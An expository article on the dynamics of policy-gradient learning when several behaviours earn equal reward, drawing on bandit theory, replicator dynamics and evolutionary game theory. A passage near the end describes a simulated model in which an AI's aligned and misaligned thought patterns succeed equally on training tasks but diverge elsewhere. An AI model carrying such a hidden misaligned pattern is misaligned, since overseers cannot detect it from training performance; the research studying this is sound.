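# Which of several equally rewarded behaviours a policy-gradient learner converges to

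## Equal rewards, softmax policies and policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a system produces a behaviour, receives a numerical reward for it, and changes so that high-scoring behaviours become more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by assigning a probability to every behaviour (the full set of probabilities is the policy) and adjusting these probabilities in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. A reward tie occurs when two or more behaviours have the same expected reward. The aim of earning more reward then gives no reason to prefer one of them, so which behaviour remains after training depends on the starting probabilities, the form of the update, the size of the steps and chance.

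Equally rewarded solutions are easy to find in school mathematics. A problem from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions asks how many digits the number 8⁵ · 5¹⁰ · 15⁵ has. Pairing the twos with the fives turns the product into 243 · 10¹⁵, which has 18 digits. Taking the base-10 logarithm, about 17.39, rounding down and adding one also gives 18. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on keeping a model's solutions varied during training, reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, produced both solutions before any reinforcement learning.

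Now suppose a developer trains that model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a typical checker, which extracts the final answer from its box, compares it with the true answer (accepting 1/2 for 0.5), and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, likewise rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the reasoning, apart from a separate reward for using the required format. Factor pairing and logarithms therefore earn the same reward, which leaves open the question of which one training will keep.

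The question comes up for most problems of this kind. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, had a language model list distinct solution methods for 1,000 competition problems, and every problem had at least four. These methods exist, but a given model may not use them. In *DyJR*, however, a judge model sorted 16 answers to each of 50 problems by method and found at least two methods on 78% of the problems before reinforcement learning, counting methods that led to wrong answers.

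Exact ties are rarer between methods than between answers. Every correct answer earns a reward of exactly 1, but a method's expected reward depends on how often it reaches the right answer. A method that succeeds nine times in ten has an expected reward of 0.9, so two methods tie only if they succeed equally often. The theory mostly covers exact ties, so it applies only approximately to methods.

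Which behaviour the learner converges to can matter a good deal, even though all of them earn the same reward. A model that loses one of two sound methods has less to fall back on when the other fails. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) also points out that behaviours that do equally well on the training tasks may be very different, and much less desirable, on other tasks.

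### The bandit and the softmax policy

The simplest setting in which a tie can occur is the multi-armed bandit. *Multi-Armed Bandits* (Albrecht and Herrmann, 2024) defines it as a repeated choice among k actions, each of which yields rewards from its own unknown distribution. An action's rewards may vary, but its expected reward stays fixed, and no choice affects later rewards. A single mathematics problem fits this definition if each complete answer counts as an action. Barzdukas and colleagues apply the same model with whole policies as the actions.

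A softmax policy gives each behaviour i an adjustable score zᵢ, its logit, and computes the probabilities from the scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Adding the same constant to all logits changes nothing, so only differences between logits count. For two behaviours A and B the difference has a direct meaning:

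log(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B

This log-ratio is the natural quantity to track when A and B earn equal reward. It is zero when A and B are equally likely and positive when A is more likely, and it grows without limit as B's probability shrinks toward zero relative to A's.

The smallest sufficient example has three behaviours. A and B both earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The policy initially chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

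| Behaviour | Reward | Starting probability | Starting logit | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.8 |

The logits in the table are the logarithms of the probabilities, but adding the same constant to all of them would give the same policy. A and B might be the two ways of counting digits, and C might be a wrong answer. The log-ratio of A's probability to B's starts at log(0.5/0.3), about 0.51.

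### Why the objective cannot settle a tie

A policy-gradient learner maximises the expected reward, which for a bandit is the average of the rewards weighted by the policy:

J = Σⱼ pⱼ rⱼ

In the example, J is p_A + p_B, which is 0.8 at the start. J reaches its maximum of 1 whenever C has probability zero, however the probability is split between A and B. For example, J is 1 if the policy always chooses A, always chooses B, chooses each half the time, or chooses them with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375.

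The same holds for any number of tied behaviours. If the best reward is r* and a policy puts all its probability on behaviours that earn r*, then J is r*. No policy can do better, because J is an average of rewards and cannot exceed the largest one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove this for RLVR, where r* is 1. They show that a policy that always gives one correct answer, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all correct answers and every mixture in between are optimal. They conclude that training dynamics alone determine which of these policies a learner reaches.

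Convergence theorems for policy gradients often don't establish which of several equally rewarded actions a learner converges to, because many of them assume a single best action. This assumption appears in Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026), and in the regret bound of *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which does allow ties among the inferior actions. The assumption is reasonable if the aim is to show that a learner finds the best reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that with the true gradient the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. They first prove this for a unique best action, then extend it to several by following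 the sum of their probabilities. In the example, this means that p_A + p_B tends to 1, but the result doesn't determine how that probability is split between A and B.

### The exact gradient

To see how the split evolves one needs the rule by which training changes the logits. Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ and takes probability from every other behaviour. Differentiating the softmax formula gives the amounts:

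∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = −pⱼpᵢ for every other j

The derivative of expected reward weights each of these changes by the reward of the behaviour concerned. Behaviour i contributes rᵢpᵢ − rᵢpᵢ², every other j contributes −rⱼpⱼpᵢ, and the negative terms together make up −pᵢJ. What remains is

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The bracket is the advantage of behaviour i, here its reward minus the average reward under the current policy. In training by exact gradient, each step adds this derivative to the logit after multiplying it by a small positive number η, the learning rate:

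zᵢ ← zᵢ + η pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

As η shrinks, the steps approach a continuous process in which each logit changes at a rate equal to probability times advantage. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) presents policy-gradient training in this continuous form alongside the natural policy gradient, a rescaled version that lacks the factor pᵢ. This factor matters for ties because A and B have equal advantages but unequal probabilities.

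The changes to the logits sum to zero, because Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ and Σᵢ pᵢJ both equal J, so some logits can rise only if others fall. The example needs C because, if A and B were the only behaviours, the average reward would be 1 under every policy, both advantages would be zero, and the exact gradient would leave the policy unchanged. C lowers the average below 1, which gives A and B a positive advantage as long as C has some probability. A softmax policy with finite logits always gives C some probability, so training approaches the flat set of optimal policies but never reaches it.

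The bandit is simpler than a language model because each behaviour has its own logit, which training can move freely. A language model is a neural network that computes the probabilities of all its answers from shared parameters, so an update meant for one answer also affects others.

### Sampled gradients, the learning rate and the baseline

The exact gradient requires the expected reward of every behaviour, which a learner in practice does not have. It has only the rewards of the behaviours it tries. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard way round this, a class of rules called REINFORCE. The learner draws one behaviour from its current policy and observes a reward R. It then changes each parameter by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline b, and the derivative of the log-probability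 of what it drew. For a softmax policy the derivative is simple. Let sᵢ be 1 if the learner drew behaviour i and 0 if it drew another. The update is then

zᵢ ← zᵢ + η(R − b)(sᵢ − pᵢ)

When the reward is above the baseline, the update raises the logit of the sampled behaviour and lowers all the others, and when the reward is below the baseline, it does the opposite. Lattimore's version of the algorithm has no baseline (b = 0), while Albrecht and Herrmann use the average of the rewards so far as the baseline.

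Williams allowed any baseline that does not depend on the behaviour just drawn, and proved that with a common learning rate the average update is then exactly η times the true gradient. For the softmax bandit the proof takes two lines. Write E for the average over the draw. Since the learner draws i with probability pᵢ,

E[b(sᵢ − pᵢ)] = b(pᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

E[(R − b)(sᵢ − pᵢ)] = E[R(sᵢ − pᵢ)] = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢJ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

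The baseline has dropped out. It has not dropped out of the individual steps, though, as the example shows. With η = 0.1, the logit of A changes after the first draw as follows:

| Behaviour drawn | Chance | Change with b = 0 | Change with b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Average over draws | | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Both columns average to 0.01, as the exact rule requires (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). Without a baseline, drawing A or B moves the logit by five times that amount, in opposite directions, even though both behaviours earn the same reward. A baseline equal to the average reward shrinks those movements, and most of the average increase then comes from C's failures. Albrecht and Herrmann give the usual reason for using a baseline, which is that it reduces the variance of the updates. Williams was more guarded, saying that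 the analysis offered no basis for comparing baselines and that the case for them rested on a general belief that they performed better.

Common baselines slightly violate Williams's condition because they include the reward just received. Albrecht and Herrmann's running average does this, and so does the baseline in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy-gradient method behind *DeepSeek-R1*. GRPO scores each answer against the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. With a group of K answers, including an answer's own reward in the mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/K, which is 15/16 for the groups of 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, but does not change its direction. GRPO then also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which departs further from the plain rule.

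With the exact gradient, a small learning rate η slows learning but barely changes the path the policy takes. With sampled gradients, η also determines how far a single random draw can move the policy. Averaging the update over several draws reduces the noise without changing the update's expected value.

### Ratio, takeover and winner

"Which behaviour does training favour?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

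As C loses probability, the tied behaviours A and B gain it, and how they divide it determines whether the ratio between them changes. If they gain in proportion to their current shares, the ratio stays at 5 to 3 and the policy tends to 0.625 and 0.375. The replicator dynamics, a standard equation of evolutionary game theory, predict the same result for types with equal payoffs. Any other division moves the log-ratio away from its starting value of 0.51.

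The ratio between two behaviours' probabilities can change without one behaviour fully replacing the other. A policy that settles at 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B has raised the log-ratio from 0.51 to 0.85 but still produces both. A fully replaces B only if the log-ratio keeps growing without limit, which depends on both the direction of the pressure on it and how long that pressure lasts.

If one behaviour does take over, the starting policy may have determined which one, or chance may have played a part. The exact gradient involves no chance, so the same start always leads to the same end. With sampled gradients, a learner that starts at 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B might end with A every time, or it might end with B in some fraction of runs, with the start affecting only the odds. Repeating the run from the same start with fresh random draws can distinguish these cases, but a single run that ends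 with A cannot. Thousands of repetitions take very little compute in a bandit simulation, but language models need far more. Each main training run in *DyJR* took about 640 GPU-hours on A800s, and the paper's repeated comparisons use three runs per method.

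## What evolutionary game theory predicts when payoffs tie

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which each member follows a fixed strategy and leaves offspring, or attracts imitators, according to the payoff it earns. The theory carries over to a single learner if payoff is read as reward and each strategy's share of the population as the probability that the learner's policy gives to a behaviour. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) sets out this translation. A result about how two strategies with equal payoffs divide a population then also applies to how a learner divides its probability between two equally rewarded behaviours, provided that the learner's probabilities change by the same rule as the population shares.

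### The replicator equation

Skyrms, in *Evolution*, a chapter of the book *Signals*, builds the rule from seasonal reproduction. Suppose type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and its members leave fᵢ offspring each on average. Its share next season is xᵢ multiplied by fᵢ/f̄, where f̄ is the average number of offspring across the whole population. Taylor and Jonker gave the continuous version in 1978, the replicator dynamics:

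dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type grows when its payoff is above average, and its growth is proportional to its share because only existing members can reproduce. A type with no members therefore never comes back, however good its payoff would be. Cabrales (2000) points out in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* that nobody is left to inherit it from or to imitate.

Dividing both sides by xᵢ shows that log xᵢ changes at the rate fᵢ − f̄. Subtracting this rate for B from the rate for A cancels the average:

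d/dt log(x_A / x_B) = f_A − f_B

The rest of the population affects the ratio between two types only through those types' payoffs. If the two payoffs are fixed and equal, the ratio stays constant.

Under the replicator equation, in the three-behaviour bandit where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, the log-ratios of A to C and B to C both grow at rate 1. The three probabilities at time t are therefore in the ratio 0.5eᵗ to 0.3eᵗ to 0.2. By time 2 they are 0.605, 0.363 and 0.033, and they tend to 0.625, 0.375 and 0. For a softmax policy, the natural policy gradient follows the replicator equation, but the ordinary policy gradient does not because it has an extra factor pᵢ.

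Over a short run, a near tie looks like an exact one, but the share of the behaviour with the higher payoff eventually approaches 1. Suppose A's expected reward exceeds B's by 0.01, as it would if one solution method succeeded one percentage point more often than another. The log of the ratio of A's share to B's then grows by 0.01 per unit of time, so the ratio takes about 408 units to go from 5:3 to 99:1. By contrast, C's share relative to B's falls to a hundredth of its initial value in under 5 units.

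### Two conditions for evolutionary stability

The fixed ratio describes what happens if nothing disturbs the population. Maynard Smith and Price asked in 1973 which strategies would survive a disturbance, namely the arrival of a few mutants playing something else. Write f(X, Y) for the payoff of strategy X against an opponent who plays Y. A strategy S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy M, one of two conditions holds:

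1. f(S, S) > f(M, S)
2. f(S, S) = f(M, S) and f(S, M) > f(M, M)

These conditions come from comparing the average payoffs of S and a mutant M. If mutants make up a small fraction ε of the population and members meet at random, S earns (1 − ε)f(S, S) + εf(S, M) and M earns (1 − ε)f(M, S) + εf(M, M). When ε is tiny, the first terms determine which strategy earns more, unless they are equal. If they are equal, the second condition requires S to do better than M in the rare meetings with mutants.

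*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the hawk-dove game, where the second condition is needed to break a tie. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight and get −1 each on average, because the harm from injuries outweighs the prize. A hawk takes the whole 2 from a dove, which gets 0, and two doves share, getting 1 each. In a population that plays hawk half the time, hawks and doves both earn 0.5, so every mutant ties on the first condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the half-and-half strategy earns 2(q − ½)² more than the mutant earns against itself. This is positive for every q except ½, so the half-and-half strategy meets the second condition and is an ESS. The replicator dynamics also push the population back to ½ from either side, since the log-ratio of hawks to doves changes at the rate 1 − 2p when hawks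 make up a share p.

This tie-break works because a hawk's payoff depends on how many other hawks there are. A bandit has no opponent, so a behaviour's expected reward is the same whatever else the policy does. With A as the incumbent and B as the mutant, f(A, A) and f(B, A) are both 1, so the first condition ties. The payoffs f(A, B) and f(B, B) are also 1, so the second condition ties too, and A is not an ESS. Neither is B or any mixture of the two. Skyrms uses the extreme case, a "game of inconsequential actions" in which all payoffs are equal. The replicator dynamics leave every point fixed, so a population that shifts slightly stays at its new position.

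*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) defines a neutrally stable strategy as one that does at least as well as any mutant that arises in small enough numbers. This weakens the second condition by replacing its last ">" with "≥". Every division of probability between A and B is neutrally stable. A mutant that sometimes plays C does worse and dies out, but one that only mixes A and B differently does equally well and can persist.

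Only the set of all mixtures of A and B is stable in the full sense. A set of strategies is evolutionarily stable if each member does at least as well against any nearby strategy as that strategy does against itself, and strictly better whenever the nearby strategy lies outside the set. Any mixture of A and B earns 1, and a strategy that plays C with probability c earns 1 − c, so the set meets this condition. Ramazi and Cao (2019) note in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* that such sets attract nearby populations under the replicator dynamics. This attraction does not determine which mixture of A and B a population reaches.

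### Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate

Two strategies can also tie against each other but earn different payoffs against a third. The standard example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Bloembergen and colleagues use, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

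Suppose the same two players meet for ten rounds. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names suggest, and tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, scoring 0 + 9 × 1 = 9. The general formulas of Ramazi and Cao give the other totals in the same way:

| Total payoff to | against always-cooperate | against tit-for-tat | against always-defect |
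|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

In a population of only tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, everybody cooperates and everybody scores 30, so every mixture is an equilibrium. Defectors break the tie. If they make up a share x_D, tit-for-tat's average payoff is higher than always-cooperate's by 9x_D, so

d/dt log(x_TFT / x_ALLC) = 9x_D

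The pressure always favours tit-for-tat, but it lasts only as long as there are defectors. One can work out where it stops. Let y be the ratio of tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and z the ratio of always-defect to always-cooperate. Dividing the rate of change of z by that of y removes time and leaves a linear equation, whose solution is

z = 16y − 2 − K·y^(10/9)

with K fixed by the starting point. If K is positive, defectors disappear where z returns to zero. The table gives the result for populations that start with equal numbers of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate.

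| Defectors at the start | Final share of tit-for-tat | Final share of always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

In the last case, defectors increase to about a quarter of the population by exploiting always-cooperate, then die out as tit-for-tat becomes more common. Tit-for-tat's share grows in every row but never reaches the whole population. The final split depends on how much defection occurred along the way.

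Which of two tied strategies selection favours depends on how each scores against the third. Ramazi and Cao study the snowdrift game, in which cooperating with a defector pays better than mutual defection. Always-cooperate therefore scores more against always-defect than tit-for-tat does, so when unconditional defectors are present, selection favours always-cooperate instead of tit-for-tat. They compare these three strategies and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Always-cooperate is the only one of the four that, whatever the payoffs, survives from at least some starting points.

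Mixtures of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate differ in how well they resist defectors. In a cooperative population with a share a of always-cooperate, a rare defector earns 14 + 36a, which exceeds the cooperators' 30 once a is above 4/9. Below that share, each mixture is neutrally stable. But while defectors are absent, no payoff difference stops always-cooperate from spreading past 4/9, and defectors can then invade. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, in which a mutant that does equally well spreads by drift and allows another to invade that could not have done so alone. The formula above also gives the outcome of the invasion. If a handful of defectors enter a half-and-half population, they multiply and then collapse, and tit-for-tat ends with a share of 0.615. If tit-for-tat makes up less than a ninth of the cooperators, the defectors take over the population.

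The example depends on there being only three strategies. If both players know that there are ten rounds, a player can copy tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, scoring 32 against tit-for-tat instead of 30. García and van Veelen avoid this by making the number of rounds uncertain and allowing any strategy. If the expected number of rounds is high enough, infinitely many strategies are then neutrally stable, but none is an ESS and none can resist every indirect invasion.

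### Drift, mutation and shocks along a line of equilibria

Payoffs don't move a population along a line of tied equilibria, so effects too weak to matter elsewhere can decide where on the line it ends up. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, call such small perturbations evolutionary drift. They observe that models of learning in games typically have connected sets of resting points instead of isolated ones. Because the stability of these sets can depend critically on drift, they argue that a model should include it.

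Mutation is the simplest perturbation to calculate. Suppose C has gone, A turns into B at rate μ_A, and B turns into A at rate μ_B. Selection contributes nothing, which leaves

dx_A/dt = μ_B x_B − μ_A x_A

The population stops changing when as many A turn into B as B turn into A. Equal rates lead to an even split. If each A turns into B at twice the rate that each B turns into A, A ends with a third of the population. The starting ratio of 5 to 3 no longer affects the final split, and dividing both rates by a million would change only the time needed to reach it. With both rates at 0.001, the distance from an even split halves every 347 units of time, and the shares keep shifting long after C has disappeared. Bloembergen and colleagues describe how random exploration in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action, similarly adds a mutation term to the replicator equation. This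 term pulls tied actions toward equal probability.

If mutants can be worse than their parents, mutation also favours the tied type whose mutants do better. Something similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of the three strategies mutates into each of the others at the same very small rate. Mutation between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate pushes them toward an even split, which would let defectors invade. But mutation also produces a few defectors, which lower always-cooperate's payoff relative to tit-for-tat's. Both effects are proportional to the mutation rate, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other as the rate falls. They balance when always-cooperate's share is about 0.31, below the invasion threshold of 4/9.

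That calculation assumes an infinite population. In a finite one, chance can carry the mixture past the danger point. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that a finite population of the same three strategies, with mutation, cycles from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. The population can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though always-defect is the only strategy that does strictly better against itself than every alternative does against it.

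Random shocks to payoffs are a different matter from random mutation. In the model of Cabrales, a shock hits all users of a strategy at once, as a change in demand would hit every firm with the same product, so it doesn't average out even in an infinite population. Suppose that A and B have equal average payoffs and independent shocks of sizes σ_A and σ_B, and that payoffs are numbers of offspring. The log-ratio then obeys

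d log(x_A / x_B) = ½(σ_B² − σ_A²)dt + σ_A dW_A − σ_B dW_B

where W_A and W_B are continuous random walks. If the shocks differ in size, the steadier type gains, because growth compounds: losing half and then gaining half leaves three quarters. If they are equally large, the log-ratio is a random walk with no preferred direction.

When the log-ratio follows a fair random walk, however, the rarer type's share rises on average. If a type with a share of 0.1 is equally likely to gain or lose one unit of log-ratio, its share becomes either 0.232 or 0.039, an average of 0.136. *Genotype by random environmental interactions gives an advantage to non-favored minor alleles* reports this advantage in finite populations with random environments, where a rare mutant behaves as if selection favoured it, although its fitness distribution is identical to the common type's.

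Cabrales also derives the dynamics from a learning model, in which people drop a strategy when its payoff falls below a standard and choose a replacement in proportion to current use. In this second version, when two strategies tie, neither one's share rises or falls on average, so the rarer one has no advantage. Without shocks, the two versions give the same equation. Cabrales remarks that such modelling choices can matter in a stochastic model even if they make no difference in a deterministic one.

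Some predictions hold despite noise. Cabrales proves that strategies which always earn less than some alternative die out if the shocks are not too large and there is no mutation. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) shows that when learners observe their payoffs with noise, such strategies disappear however large the noise is, and strict equilibria, where any deviation lowers the payoff, remain stable. In the bandit, these results rule out C but don't determine the division between A and B, because switching between them doesn't change the payoff.

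### Cross learning and random takeover

The replicator dynamics also arise from a very simple learning rule, which Cross proposed in 1973. The learner draws a behaviour i from its policy and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. With step size α, it raises the probability of i by αr(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ by αrpⱼ. A reward of 0 changes nothing. The rule adjusts the probabilities directly and has no logits. One step from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with α = 0.1 gives:

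| Behaviour drawn | Chance | New p_A | New p_B | New p_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average over draws | | 0.51 | 0.306 | 0.184 |

The average probabilities of A and B are still in the ratio 5 to 3. This holds in general. The probability of behaviour i rises by αrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with probability pᵢ and, for every other behaviour j, falls by αrⱼpᵢ with probability pⱼ. Its expected change is therefore αpᵢ(rᵢ − J), where J is the average reward. This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size α.

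Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. In this limit, the steps become small while their number grows in proportion, so the random deviations average out. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in three games, and the learners' paths followed the replicator dynamics precisely. As Garrido-Merchán states it, the theorem holds over any fixed finite stretch of time, but it does not cover a learner that runs forever with a fixed step size. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, also show that three step-by-step models can behave very differently even in two-strategy games, although all three have the replicator dynamics as their limit.

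With tied rewards the long run looks nothing like the replicator path. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, analyse Cross's rule for two arms that pay either 1 or 0. Let both pay 1 with the same probability q, and let X be the current probability of choosing A. With probability Xq the learner draws A and succeeds, which raises X by α(1 − X). With probability (1 − X)q it draws B and succeeds, which lowers X by αX. The average change is

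αqX(1 − X) − αq(1 − X)X = 0

So the expected next value of X always equals its current value, which makes X a martingale. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge. X(1 − X) is zero only when one arm has all the probability, and Lamberton and colleagues show that each step multiplies the average of X(1 − X) by 1 − qα². With a constant step size, this average therefore tends to zero, and one arm takes over in every run, apart from exceptions of probability zero. The average of X over runs stays constant, so the fraction of runs in which A takes over equals A's initial probability.

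With any number of tied arms, each arm takes over with a probability equal to its initial share, because one can treat that arm as A and all the others together as B. In population genetics, *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit* uses the same martingale argument to find the probability that one type replaces another in a finite population. Without selection, that probability is again the replacing type's initial share.

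Takeover by chance does not contradict Börgers and Sarin's result, because it takes longer as the step size α shrinks. If the arms always pay 1, the average of X(1 − X) halves every 69 updates with a step size of 0.1 and about every 6,900 with a step size of 0.01. Time in the replicator equation advances by α per update, so these intervals are 6.9 and 69 units of that time. A small enough step size keeps the learner close to the replicator path for any fixed length of that time, but at any fixed step size the learner leaves the path if the run is long enough.

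The bandit with the failing behaviour C works the same way. C never earns a reward, so its probability never rises. A's share of the successful behaviours, p_A/(p_A + p_B), starts at 0.625. In the table above, it becomes 0.671 after drawing A and 0.549 after drawing B, and stays at 0.625 after drawing C, so on average it doesn't change. In the long run, the policy converges to A in 62.5% of runs and to B in 37.5%. The average final policy over many runs is therefore the replicator endpoint, 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, although no single run ends there.

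A learner can end up with a mixture of tied arms if its step sizes shrink quickly enough. Lamberton and colleagues prove that this has a positive chance of happening whenever the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. One such schedule reproduces Pólya's urn, in which a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the proportion of red balls converges in every run, and its limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

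A smaller constant step size has no such effect on a tie, although it matters a great deal when the arms differ. If two arms succeed 90% and 80% of the time and start out equally likely to be chosen, a bound from Lamberton and colleagues puts the chance of ending on the worse arm below 19% for a step size of 0.01 and below 2% for 0.001. If both arms succeed 90% of the time instead, the learner ends on each in half the runs at either step size.

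## Theory of the exact gradient: the behaviour that starts likelier gains

When a softmax policy follows the exact gradient, the ratio between two tied behaviours moves steadily in favour of the one that started out more likely. If training continued forever, that behaviour would end up with all the probability. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio stays fixed.

### Why the ratio moves

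With very small steps, each logit changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J), its probability times its advantage. Let A and B both earn the best reward, r*. Their log-ratio is z_A − z_B, so

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A(r* − J) − p_B(r* − J) = (p_A − p_B)(r* − J)

The exact gradient multiplies each behaviour's advantage by its probability, so the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours gets the larger push. In the running example, where A, B and C start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only C fails, the log-ratio of A to B initially grows at (0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04 per unit of time.

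The extra factor comes from the softmax formula. Raising the logit of a behaviour with probability 0.001 hardly changes the policy, so it hardly changes the average reward, and the gradient for that logit is tiny. The natural policy gradient removes the factor by measuring distance between policies instead of between logits. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

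The likelier behaviour never loses its lead. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, gives a short proof in a July 2026 post. Suppose A starts likelier than B and at least one behaviour earns less than r*. The rate above is positive whenever p_A exceeds p_B, because a softmax policy always gives the worse behaviour some probability, which keeps J below r*. For B to catch up, the log-ratio would have to fall to zero, but it rises as long as A is likelier.

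The argument also holds for steps of finite size. One update with learning rate η adds η(p_A − p_B)(r* − J) to the log-ratio, which is positive for any η. With η = 0.1, the first update in the example raises the log-ratio from 0.511 to 0.515.

Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and illustrates it with five simulated paths, each with different starting probabilities for the two equally rewarded behaviours. In every path, the behaviour that starts out more likely comes to dominate.

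### A difference that stays constant

Barzdukas and colleagues, who published the first proof that Geodesic knows of, use a change of variables that also shows how far the ratio moves. For each behaviour, let vᵢ = exp(−zᵢ), which is large when the behaviour is unlikely. If Z is the sum of all the exp(zⱼ), then pᵢ = 1/(vᵢZ), and the ratio p_A/p_B equals v_B/v_A. By the chain rule,

dvᵢ/dt = −vᵢ × pᵢ(rᵢ − J) = −(rᵢ − J)/Z

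The product of vᵢ and pᵢ is 1/Z for every behaviour, so the troublesome factor of probability has gone. Two tied behaviours have the same rᵢ, which means that v_A and v_B fall at exactly the same rate and the difference between them stays constant. Call this difference c = v_B − v_A, which is positive if A starts likelier. Then

p_A / p_B = (v_A + c) / v_A = 1 + c / v_A

As long as some worse behaviour has nonzero probability, J is below r* and v_A falls, so the ratio strictly rises. Barzdukas and colleagues call this "amplification".

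The proof is for a bandit whose actions are whole policies. The learner is therefore a mixture of fixed component policies, and rᵢ is the average reward of component i over the training tasks.

Geodesic uses the same kind of mixture to model an AI system's thinking, with an ineffective, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought as its components. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeed equally often on the training task but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Geodesic simulated three runs that all started with mostly the ineffective pattern but had different splits between the other two. The runs performed indistinguishably on the training task, but only the one that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well elsewhere.

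### The likeliest tied behaviour takes all

The ratio can keep rising without one behaviour taking all the probability. If v_A levelled off at a positive value, the policy would settle on a mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that behaviours with less than the best reward lose all their probability, but they do not determine how the tied behaviours divide it in the limit. We can determine this using another conserved quantity, the sum of the logits.

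The first step is to show that the logits of the worse behaviours fall without bound, which Barzdukas and colleagues do as part of their proof. If behaviour k earns less than r*, vₖ − v_A grows at the rate (r* − rₖ)/Z, so its total growth depends on the integral of 1/Z over all time. If that integral were finite, every v would converge. Some would have to converge to zero, because otherwise the logits would settle at a policy where the gradient is not zero. But Barzdukas and colleagues show that those v cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t. Z would then grow at most in proportion to t, which would make the integral of 1/Z infinite, a contradiction. The integral is therefore infinite, and since v_A never increases, vₖ must go to infinity and its logit to minus infinity.

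In the running example, a simpler argument shows that C's logit falls without bound. Suppose it stayed above some floor. The logits of A and B only rise, and the sum of all three is fixed, so A's and B's logits would stay below some ceiling. C's probability would then stay above some positive number, so C's logit would keep falling at no less than a certain speed and eventually drop below the floor.

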